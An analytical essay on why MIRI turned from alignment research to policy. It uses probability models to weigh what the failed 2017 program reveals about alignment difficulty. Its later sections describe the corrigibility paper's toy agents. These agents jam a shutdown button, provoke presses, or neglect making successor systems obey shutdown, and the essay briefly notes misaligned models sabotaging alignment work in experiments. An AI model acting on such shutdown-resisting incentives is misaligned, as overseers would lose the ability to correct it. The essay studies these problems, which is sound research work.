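# What MIRI's Turn Away from Alignment Research Says About AI Risk

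## What MIRI tried, what it gave up and what it announced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. It was among the first organizations to study how to make such systems safe, and for most of its history it did this through technical research. In December 2020 it reported that its main research project had largely failed. By January 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it now campaigns for a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI.

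Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine that interviewed MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote that his warning carries more weight because he spent a decade on the technical problem before giving up on that route. If the people who worked longest on a problem walk away from it, the problem is probably hard. But people also walk away for other reasons, so the strength of MIRI's turn as evidence about alignment depends on what exactly MIRI tried and what it said when it stopped.

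The technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The problem arises because developers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train a large network of numbers by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the network's errors, and the resulting system performs well for reasons they cannot simply read from the numbers. Soares told Exame that such systems learn tendencies rather than follow instructions. In training they work through hundreds of millions of hard problems and pick up whatever behaviour helps, which can include gathering resources and cheating. People can correct a bad tendency in a system weaker than they are, but Soares argues that they would get no second try with a system able to defeat their attempts at correction.

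An estimate of AI risk depends on how difficult alignment is, but also on how soon very capable systems arrive and whether companies and governments hold back from building them.

### From speeding AI up to making it safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By MIRI's later account, Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 he turned the institute to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. The change was probably less abrupt than that date suggests. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms from 2000 onwards was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving"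 AI.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI focused more on building communities and drawing attention to risks that could end human civilization than on research. The communities included the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in better reasoning. In 2013 MIRI moved to agent foundations, its mathematical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making. Typical questions were how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it should reason when the truth lies outside every hypothesis it can consider. MIRI's researchers thought that progress on alignment often stalled because people lacked the right concepts, and they hoped that simple formal models would provide them.

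In 2017, MIRI began a research program that involved more engineering than its work on agent foundations. The program sought a basis for AI that people could align and that didn't rely on gradient descent. MIRI kept most of this work unpublished. By December 2019, it felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

By that point MIRI had changed its main strategy four times in under twenty years. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, has described this as deliberate, saying that if an old strategy turns out to be wrong, MIRI should ditch it and move on. An organization that changes direction every three to seven years was fairly likely to do so again by 2024, whatever the state of alignment, and MIRI had put research second once before.

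### The December 2020 statement

In a year-end update (MIRI, 2020), Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was reporting their confidence in the project, and cited no negative experimental result or proof that the approach could not work.

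He also said that he did not know why it had failed, and named three possible causes: poor implementation by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. If MIRI executed the work badly, a better team might have succeeded with the same ideas, and the failure is evidence about MIRI. If the theory was flawed, MIRI chose the wrong approach and others may still work. Only inherent difficulty would make the failure direct evidence that the problem is hard. Soares had access to the unpublished work and could not tell which cause was responsible, so nobody should expect to infer it merely from the fact that the project ended.

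Soares added that the loss of hope came partly from a sense that the work was moving too slowly for the time available. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding what had gone wrong in the approach. Some staff tried to do that, some turned to different experiments, and others left.

MIRI applied the words "largely failed" only to its 2017 program, so it would be too broad to say that MIRI's research failed. That program had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, but MIRI had also been pursuing many other lines of research, and the same update presented several of them with evident satisfaction. Scott Garrabrant had produced Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent that does not take the boundary between the agent and its surroundings as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism,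 a theory of reasoning for cases where the true state of the world may be missing from the reasoner's list of possibilities. Evan Hubinger had written a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them far closer to ordinary machine learning than anything in the 2017 program.

MIRI's research leaders also wrote in the update that they remained pessimistic about most of other alignment researchers' proposals. They had held this view before the 2017 program failed, and they did not present the failure as the reason for it. The possible next steps MIRI listed were all research: housing a more varied set of approaches to alignment, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying insights from the 2017 program forward in another form. Policy was not among them, so the collapse of MIRI's main project had not been enough to make it put policy first by December 2020.

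### Regrouping, and the January 2024 update

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans, continued its older research on a smaller scale, argued with other people in the field and wrote up its bleak view of the situation. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he considered the position "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone.

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. In March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. In the autumn, Bourgon took over as chief executive and Soares became president. In a January 2024 update, Bourgon set out the new strategy. MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, explain its reasons to a broad public in support of that aim, and keep funding some research as a lower priority than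 the other two. Six months later, the agent foundations team left to work independently because, MIRI said, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available.

MIRI says it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving to communication and governance only in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two decisions. In spring 2024, Harlan Stewart, who joined the communications team that year, summed up the change by saying that MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

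It is tempting to compress all this into "MIRI gave up on alignment because it is too hard". The January 2024 update in fact contains three separate claims:

- The 2017 program failed.
- The alignment field as a whole is very unlikely to succeed in time.
- Policy and communication are now a better use of MIRI's effort than research.

The evidence that the program failed is Soares's 2020 statement, which Bourgon later quoted. Bourgon left out the sentence about the three possible causes, so someone who reads only his later document would not learn that the program's own director could not say why it failed.

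The claim about the field is much larger, and it combines how much work alignment needs with how much time remains to do it. Bourgon's written statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023 is a better source for MIRI's opinion of the difficulty alone. He called alignment "a surprisingly difficult technical problem" that humanity is nowhere near solving. He also said that MIRI remained hopeful it was solvable in principle, given a large research effort that might take generations. So MIRI's official position was that the work would take far longer than the world was likely to allow, but never that alignment is impossible.

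MIRI thought its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but preferred them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. It turned to policy partly because the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. In a note to the update, one staff member dissented, arguing that a push on policy could help in the short term but that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the longer run and should stay a substantial focus. The dissenter did not dispute that the 2017 program had failed, but disagreed about what MIRI should do next.

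Each claim could be true without the others. MIRI's program could have failed while another group's methods were working well, which would have left the field's prospects almost unchanged. The field could have been too slow even if the 2017 program had gone tolerably well, because years of engineering would have remained even with sound foundations. Policy could have been the best use of MIRI's time even if alignment was only moderately hard, provided that governments had just begun to listen and few others were willing to deliver MIRI's message. Through 2021 and 2022, for example, MIRI's leaders thought the field was failing but still placed more hope in a technical solution than in an agreement among governments.

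### What MIRI does now

The best-known product of the new strategy is a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods anything like today's, every person on Earth will die, so governments should prevent anyone from building one. Exame described the book as marking the point where Soares gave up on the technical route. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put it at around 10%.

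At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) reported that it had roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more. The following summer's newsletter, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), introduced a channel that publishes AI news and commentary daily. It also included a long list of interviews and debates, and an op-ed calling on the US government to lead a global halt.

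MIRI still does technical research, but most of it is now about governance. Its Technical Governance Team studies how governments could enforce limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, prohibit dangerous AI research and verify that members comply. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six workshop papers in the same line of research. For one of them, the team built a classifier that detects whether a chip is training an AI model from signs such as its memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. Another paper, less encouraging for MIRI's own program, found that a developer could spread training across many small clusters, each below the size that triggers monitoring, and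 exceed the highest threshold in current regulation with under $4 billion of hardware. All this work is meant to buy time for others to find out how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, a problem the work itself does not solve.

### How much more likely was the pivot if alignment is very hard?

An outsider who wants to learn from all this needs two ideas from probability, and a neighbour with an umbrella is enough to explain them. Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain. That is the prior, the probability of a claim before a particular piece of evidence counts. Now the neighbour leaves home carrying an umbrella, which she does on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The umbrella is four times as probable if rain is coming as if it is not, and this number, 4, is the likelihood ratio. To combine the two, write the prior as odds and multiply:

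odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplied by 4, the odds become even, and the chance of rain rises to 50%.

Another neighbour is more cautious and carries an umbrella on 95% of rainy days and 90% of dry ones. Her likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so seeing her with an umbrella raises the chance of rain from 20% to about 21%. Although she almost always carries an umbrella when it rains, it is almost worthless as evidence because she would probably have carried it on a dry day too.

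Alignment may be very hard, in the sense that it needs far more research than anyone has done so far. MIRI's pivot is evidence for this only to the extent that the pivot was more likely if alignment is very hard than if it is not. If alignment is very hard, a small institute that worked on it for years would probably fail and might well turn to something else. But MIRI might also have pivoted if alignment were only moderately hard, because it chose a poor method or carried it out badly, because its leaders were pessimists from the start, because they thought time was short, or because a new audience had begun to listen. The more likely that was, the less the pivot should change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is.

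## How much a failed search says about the difficulty of a problem

Too few institutes have tried to align advanced AI for anyone to know how often an institute would fail or change course if the problem were hard, or if it were easier. Those probabilities have to come from a model of how research succeeds and fails. The model has to cover both the failure of MIRI's 2017 program and the later pivot, but the failure is more direct evidence about how hard alignment is.

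### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote an essay about problems whose difficulty nobody can guess to within a factor of ten. His examples include an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and a concrete description of human values, which is closely related to alignment. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well.

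Cotton-Barratt treats each problem as having a threshold of effort, below which work achieves nothing and at which the problem is completely solved. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so we have to assign probabilities to its possible values. If no tenfold range deserves more than about 30% of the total probability, he suggests spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the effort, which gives every tenfold range the same share. The threshold is then as likely to fall between 10 and 100 researcher-years (years of one person's full-time work) as between 10,000 and 100,000, though covering the second range takes a thousand times as much work.

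Let x be the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and y the most. The chance that a group has succeeded by the time it has spent effort z is:

chance of success = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

A group that has put effort z into a problem without finding a solution learns that the threshold for solving it is above z, provided it would have recognised a solution. This rules out only the easier possibilities, those below z, so the group scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 100% again.

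### A group that fails after 100 researcher-years

Suppose alignment needs between 10 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each of the five tenfold steps in that range has a 20% probability. The hard hypothesis, that alignment needs more than 10,000 researcher-years, covers the top two steps, so its prior is 40%.

Now a group spends 100 researcher-years and fails, which rules out the step from 10 to 100. Two of the four remaining steps are above 10,000, so the probability of the hard hypothesis rises from 40% to 50%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. If the hard hypothesis is true, the group was certain to fail. If it is false, the threshold lies in one of the three lower steps, and the group had a 2/3 chance of failing. Dividing 1 by 2/3 gives a ratio of 1.5, which turns odds of 40 to 60 into even odds.

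This assumes that the group would certainly have found any solution within its reach. Real groups choose bad approaches or carry out good ones badly. Suppose the group had only a 30% chance of finding a solution that required 100 researcher-years or less. It would then fail in the 80% of cases where the threshold is above 100 and in 70% of the other 20%, so its total chance of failure would be 80% + 14% = 94%. The hard hypothesis accounts for 40 of those 94 points, or about 43%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.11.

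The 100 and the 30% are placeholders for MIRI's actual effort and skill, and the range of the prior is a guess too. Changing the range gives these results:

| Researcher-years that alignment might need | Hard hypothesis before the failure | After, if the group would surely find a solution within reach | After, if it had a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000,000 | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| 10 to 100,000 | 25% | 33% | 27% |
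| 10 to 100,000,000 | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 33% | 50% | 37% |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a fallible group, the failure never moves the estimate by more than about four points, while the choice of range moves the starting figure from 25% to 57%. Two people who disagree about how hard alignment is will probably still disagree by almost as much after both account for the failure. Anyone who was already sure that alignment needs at least 100 researcher-years learns nothing from it.

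A failure can still be a good reason to stop. In the first version of the example, the first 100 researcher-years had a 20% chance of success, and the next 100 would have only about 7.5%. A group could sensibly decide that its time would be better used elsewhere, even if it had learned little about whether the problem needs 10,000 researcher-years.

### Objections to the even spread

Cotton-Barratt calls the even spread crude and says it doesn't suit some cases, such as a problem with a large, predictable component. If any solution to alignment includes at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine engineering and testing, everyone should have expected a group not to have solved it after 100 researcher-years. He also notes that people working on a problem usually learn more than that they haven't solved it, since they can often see that a solution is not close.

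Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has debated MIRI at length, starts from a different prior. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said that many randomly chosen algorithm problems are impossible, and that most of the possible ones can be solved fairly soon, many within a year of effort and many of the others within ten or a hundred. He thinks problems that are solvable but need a huge effort are rare. If we reflect this view in the example by giving the five steps 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% instead of 20% each, the hard hypothesis starts at 15%, and the fallible group's failure raises it to 17%.

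Christiano's argument is strongest for problems that someone can state cleanly. He granted that a messier problem is more likely to be possible but laborious, and making a real AI system safe looks messy. His view of early failure matches the model's result. He said a person should infer "not much" about a problem's difficulty from a few failed attempts, because such problems are often solved after ten years of work.

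Mathematical conjectures provide a rough empirical check. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) collects 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The simplest pattern that fits the waiting times is a constant 1% chance of resolution per year, which makes the average wait 100 years. Under that pattern, more than half of all conjectures would be resolved between 10 and 100 years after they were stated, a much higher concentration than an even spread would give. A conjecture that has stood for fifty years would also have the same expected remaining wait as a new one. If beliefs about alignment had this shape, with an average of 10,000 researcher-years, a failure after 100 researcher-years would raise the probability of the hard hypothesis only from 36.8% to 37.2%.

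The data can't settle the matter, however. Hisano and Sornette found that several other distributions fitted about as well, and that their list probably omits many conjectures proved quickly. They also measured time in calendar years, even though the number of mathematicians was growing. And a few centuries of records are too short to reveal a spread over five powers of ten.

Failure counts for slightly more under a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and trails off gradually toward very large values. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, whose working paper on predicting advanced AI appears in MIRI's *New Paper*, argued for this distribution. If its shape is set so that the hard hypothesis starts at 35%, the fallible group's failure raises that probability to 39%.

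None of these distributions allows for a problem that nobody can solve. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson asked how decades of failure to build human-level AI should affect forecasts of its arrival, and his central estimate included a 10% chance that nobody can build it. If alignment also has a 10% chance of being impossible and the even spread covers the other 90%, the chance that it is impossible or needs more than 10,000 researcher-years starts at 46% and rises to 49% after the fallible group fails.

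Davidson's main finding also applies here. He measured effort in percentage increases, for the same reason that Cotton-Barratt uses logarithms, and found that the failure to build human-level AI so far was only weak evidence that it was far off. His estimate depended mostly on his starting assumption. When he raised the assumed chance of success in the first year of research from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the probability of human-level AI by 2036 rose from 1% to 9%.

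### An estimate in researcher-years

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP (a famous question in theoretical computer science) to impossible. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) tried to measure these difficulties in person-years. He estimated that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million, and that AI safety and alignment have taken 3,600 to 27,000 so far, with a middle value near 10,000. He thinks the alignment work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% without the more routine part, and places its difficulty between steam-engine safety and Apollo.

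Dividing the effort so far by Dearnaley's middle value for the share of the work done gives a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, and the extremes give 18,000 to 270,000. All of these figures are above 10,000, so the hard hypothesis is true on his numbers. Yet Dearnaley has grown less worried about AI over the past five years, so a person can believe the hypothesis without sharing MIRI's pessimism.

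These figures are rough. Dearnaley got the estimates of effort from AI chatbots, and ChatGPT's estimates of the work done so far were 3,500 to 7,900 person-years one time and 12,000 to 26,000 another. He calls the 10% a gut feeling. It also assumes that progress accumulates, whereas under Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, solving 10% of a problem counts for nothing. Aviation safety is a case where progress does accumulate, because engineers add one precaution after another.

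Still, by this estimate, the whole field's failure to solve alignment is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than one group's failure. If the field has spent even 3,600 person-years without solving it, the even spread from 10 to 1,000,000 puts the hard hypothesis at 82%, compared with 50% after one group's 100 researcher-years. Both figures assume that the search would have found any solution within reach. If it had only a 30% chance of doing so, they fall to 47% and 43%. MIRI's work is part of the field's total, so its failure shouldn't be counted again separately.

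As an exception, Dearnaley says alignment might depend on an abstract advance that very few people are pursuing, or that nobody has thought of. In that case, most of the person-years so far went to the wrong work, and only a small number of them count. He doubts this, but says it is a common opinion among people who think alignment is close to P versus NP in difficulty. For someone who holds that opinion and thinks MIRI was among the few groups looking in the right place, MIRI's failure is a much larger share of the relevant evidence.

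A researcher-year is also a less stable unit than it used to be, because AI systems now do some of the work. Dearnaley expects their share to grow, though more slowly in alignment than elsewhere, because misaligned models have sabotaged alignment work in experiments. If AI systems take over much of the research, 10,000 researcher-years of work could be done quickly.

Difficulty is only one part of risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, does not expect people to fail if alignment only requires training away easily detected bad behaviour. Dickens (2026) replied in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that humanity would probably die even then.

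### From the failure to the decision to pivot

Someone who knows little about the 2017 program may start from the pivot. Let b, the baseline pivot chance, be the probability that MIRI would have pivoted even if the hard hypothesis were false. Let s be the probability that difficulty itself causes a pivot if the hypothesis is true.

If alignment is very hard, MIRI can pivot because of the difficulty or for any of the reasons that would have applied anyway. It stays with research only if neither trigger goes off. If the triggers are independent, the chance of that is (1 − b)(1 − s), and MIRI pivots in all other cases. Dividing by the chance of a pivot when the hypothesis is false gives:

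likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − b)(1 − s)] ÷ b

Suppose, purely for illustration, that b and s are both 50%. MIRI then pivots 75% of the time if alignment is very hard and 50% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 40% prior that alignment is very hard to 50%. With s still at 50%, setting b to 80% gives a ratio of 1.125 and a posterior of 43%, and setting b to 20% gives a ratio of 3 and a posterior of 67%.

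The ratio can't exceed 1/b, because the top of the fraction is at most 1, its value if MIRI was certain to pivot when faced with a very hard problem. With b at 50%, the ratio is at most 2, and a 40% prior can't rise above 57%. This limit holds whether or not the triggers are independent, and an outsider can calculate it from b without knowing s.

An honest and capable organization can have a high b, because b covers more than bad luck, bad judgment and self-interest. If alignment needs 2,000 researcher-years, the hard hypothesis is false, but a small institute would still fail at it and might well move on. In the example above, the fallible group fails 90% of the time even when the hypothesis is false.

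Multiplying the ratio for the failure by the ratio for the pivot counts the failure twice, because the failure is one of the causes of the pivot. The group described earlier, which is certain to find any solution within its reach, always fails if the hard hypothesis is true and fails two-thirds of the time if it is false. Suppose it pivots after 60% of its failures, however hard the problem is, and never after a success. The chance of a pivot is then 60% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. The failure alone gives the same ratio, so the pivot adds no evidence. Multiplying the two ratios would give 2.25 and raise the probability of the hard hypothesis to 60%, when the correct figure is 50%.

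Once an outsider has taken the failure into account, they should ask only how much likelier a pivot was, given that failure, if alignment is very hard than if it is not. This ratio is more than 1 if MIRI's leaders learned something about the difficulty beyond the fact that the program had failed. They may have, since they had seen the unpublished work. But they probably learned little more from the failure itself than an outsider can, because Soares could not say what had caused it.

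### Blaming the approach or blaming the problem

The worked example used a single figure, 30%, to cover every way of missing a solution within reach. The economics paper *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes failure caused by a bad approach from failure caused by a hard problem. In its model, a solver thinks up approaches, each at some cost, and divides effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed one never works. A valid approach succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only that success hasn't come yet.

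When a first approach fails, the solver should come to suspect both that the approach is invalid and that the problem is hard. Wu shows that as a second approach also begins to fail, the solver should attribute some of the first failure to the problem instead of the first approach. The first approach then looks more likely to be valid than it did when the solver dropped it, so the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, returning to an old approach would never be worthwhile.

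The solver's belief that the problem is hard follows this rule:

chance that the problem is hard = hS ÷ (hS + (1 − h)E)

In this formula, h is the prior probability that the problem is hard, S is the probability that everything tried so far would fail if the problem is hard, and E is the same probability if it is easy. In one of Wu's illustrations, the problem is as likely to be hard as easy, half of all approaches are valid, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem. One unit of effort is the average time a valid approach needs on a hard problem. After one unit of failed effort on one approach, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 55%. After five units without success, it is 50.2% if they all went to one approach and 72% if one unit went to each of five approaches.

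Persisting with a single approach reveals little about a problem's difficulty because, after a long failure, the solver becomes almost sure that the approach is flawed, and a flawed approach fails on easy problems as well as hard ones. Wu proves more generally that, as effort on a fixed set of approaches grows without limit, the solver's belief that the problem is hard returns to its prior level.

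How much can be learned about a problem's difficulty from a failed search depends on what "hard" means. In Wu's basic model, difficulty makes valid approaches slower but not rarer. He also considers a broader version in which difficulty can change the whole distribution of how fast approaches succeed. The number of different approaches tried still matters most. If 10% of approaches are valid for a hard problem and 30% for an easy one, complete failure on one approach raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 56%, and complete failure on five raises it to 78%.

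Wu's solver also never gives up on a hard problem unless "hard" means impossible. Once the existing approaches look exhausted, its belief about the difficulty drifts back toward the prior, and it becomes worthwhile to think up another approach. MIRI, which thinks alignment is solvable in principle, was still considering only further research in December 2020, much as Wu's solver would have done. Explaining why MIRI later put policy first requires something his model leaves out, such as a deadline or a better use for the effort.

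The jump from 50% to 72% also depends on the five approaches succeeding or failing independently. A single research group rarely has five independent approaches, because its projects tend to share assumptions about what a solution must look like. If a shared assumption is wrong, all the projects built on it can fail even when the problem is only moderately difficult, so five such failures provide little more evidence of difficulty than one.

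## Whether the failure tested alignment or one approach to it

In its 2017 program, MIRI tried to do without gradient descent. Most alignment work elsewhere is prosaic alignment, which means trying to align AI built with today's machine-learning methods, without new theoretical foundations. The failure is therefore direct evidence about an approach that almost nobody else was taking. It counts against prosaic alignment only if whatever stopped MIRI would stop other researchers too.

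### What the 2017 program was for

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) is MIRI's fullest public account of the program. The program's most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimization, the process by which a computer searches for something that works well. Modern AI does this with gradient descent. MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly but whose products people could understand and direct from the start. It didn't have to be as fast or as easy to use. MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that a program could carry out transparently, and planned computer experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied that way.

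Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Their goal was what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example is infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700. A student can handle it today because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. He warned that the new methods would not soon perform practical tasks such as sorting cat pictures, and that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract argument. But he also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would open a way to attack every basic alignment problem.

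A general-purpose replacement for gradient descent would be a remarkable achievement even apart from its value for safety. A large field took decades to make gradient descent work as well as it does. A small team could easily fail to find a substitute in three or four years whether aligning ordinary neural networks is easy, hard or impossible, so the failure is almost no evidence about prosaic alignment.

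MIRI had avoided gradient descent because it believed a very capable system built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align in practice. MIRI held that belief before the program began, and the program didn't test it. MIRI's leaders didn't plan to test it next, either. In December 2020 MIRI said its next research directions would probably not resemble the ones popular elsewhere.

The failure removed a fallback. If prosaic alignment has a 50% chance of working and MIRI's route had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one works was 52.5%, and it falls to 50% if MIRI's route closes for good. For someone who gives prosaic alignment only 2% and gave MIRI's route 10%, the total drops from about 12% to 2%. The same failure could therefore greatly reduce the chance of success as MIRI's leaders see it, but barely change the estimate of an outsider who never shared their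 pessimism about prosaic alignment.

### The argument that every approach meets the same obstacle

MIRI's leaders have a reason for extending their pessimism to other people's work. In an essay on rival plans, Soares argued that nearly all of them miss a difficulty he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to carry over to situations far from its training, but the good behaviour people trained into it will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but once they were clever enough to build a technological culture, they invented birth control.

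In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky explains why he expects AI systems to become capable without acquiring the goals their developers intended. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a wrong goal can go uncorrected because it can produce the right behaviour in every situation that comes up in training. Developers also have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on the results once it is strong. Yudkowsky thinks some version of this problem would arise even without today's methods.

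Soares asked how each plan would survive the turn. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another is to train a second system to report what the first has learned. He expected the second system's reports to become unreliable just as the first began inventing its own concepts. A third is to split AI into narrow services. He thought either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain the whole alignment problem.

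He was kinder to interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, and to John Wentworth's idea that different minds converge on the same basic concepts. He doubted either would succeed in time, but thought success in either could help with the real problem. He admitted that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans, and he had shown few of his imaginary dialogues to the people in them.

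Soares's conclusion was milder than most summaries of MIRI's position. He called alignment "normally hard" and said very little effort was going into solving it. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he said it was flatly false that he was pessimistic because the problem was extraordinarily difficult technically. A big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the parts he considered central. He therefore rejects the inference that alignment must be extraordinarily hard because he changed course. The hard hypothesis could still be true on his view, since a normally hard scientific problem can take far more than 10,000 researcher-years.

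Paul Christiano (2022) accepts part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties and that few researchers work effectively on the problems that matter most. But he argues that good behaviour doesn't have to survive one great jump from weak to strong systems, because developers will keep training their systems as the systems gradually improve. He also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. If someone bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he would expect them to have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully supervised the breeding, he thinks it might break down only far beyond that range.

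Neither analogy can settle how neural networks will behave. Even if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, MIRI's failure is evidence about other approaches only if that difficulty stopped MIRI, and Soares could not say what had stopped it. A search for a new optimization method could easily stall long before anyone had a system capable enough for its abilities to generalize further than its goals. An outsider should judge the argument on its merits and not count the end of the 2017 program as confirmation.

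### Corrigibility, and where the formulas broke

MIRI kept most of the 2017 program private, but it published its work on corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility would be very useful because developers who got a system's goals wrong at first could still fix them. But a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on.

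Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to a small model. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The programmers have one utility function, N, for normal work, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

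- shuts down if someone presses the button
- has no incentive to prevent the press
- has no incentive to cause the press
- builds new systems only if they obey the button too
- otherwise maximizes N.

The obvious combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if someone does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent expects 6 points. If it loses only 1 point by jamming the button, it gets 9 for certain, so it jams the button. Now suppose shutting down is worth 20. The agent expects 15 points if it does nothing, and close to 20 if it can provoke someone into pressing the button while losing few points, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both values to 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. If a stroke of luck makes its normal work worth more than 10, it again has a reason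 to prevent a press.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference that keeps the two cases equal. The version in the paper adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = expected N if nobody presses − expected S if someone presses

Both expectations depend on the agent's first action, so the correction changes with that action. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. If someone does press it, the agent shuts down, because the correction is by then a fixed number and cannot affect which action scores best.

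This version fails in two ways. First, suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machines, and it would take slightly more work to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. The agent won't do that work, because even if S gives a very low score to a shutdown in which the machines keep running, the correction restores every point the agent would lose. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the extra work and however large the loss.

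In the other failure, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N, given that the button isn't pressed, would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if arranging a shutdown after bad news could prevent the bad news. In a more realistic setting, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown for every outcome except the best.

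Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They thought the construction problem was worse, because an agent that acts exactly like an N-maximizer until someone presses the button has no reason to use resources to keep it working. They suspected no simple combination of N and S would work. They also expected the eventual account of corrigibility to look nothing like theirs, and thought it might have to abandon utility maximization. They had proved that particular formulas fail, which is much weaker than proving that nobody can build a corrigible system.

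### From a missing formula to an unworkable idea

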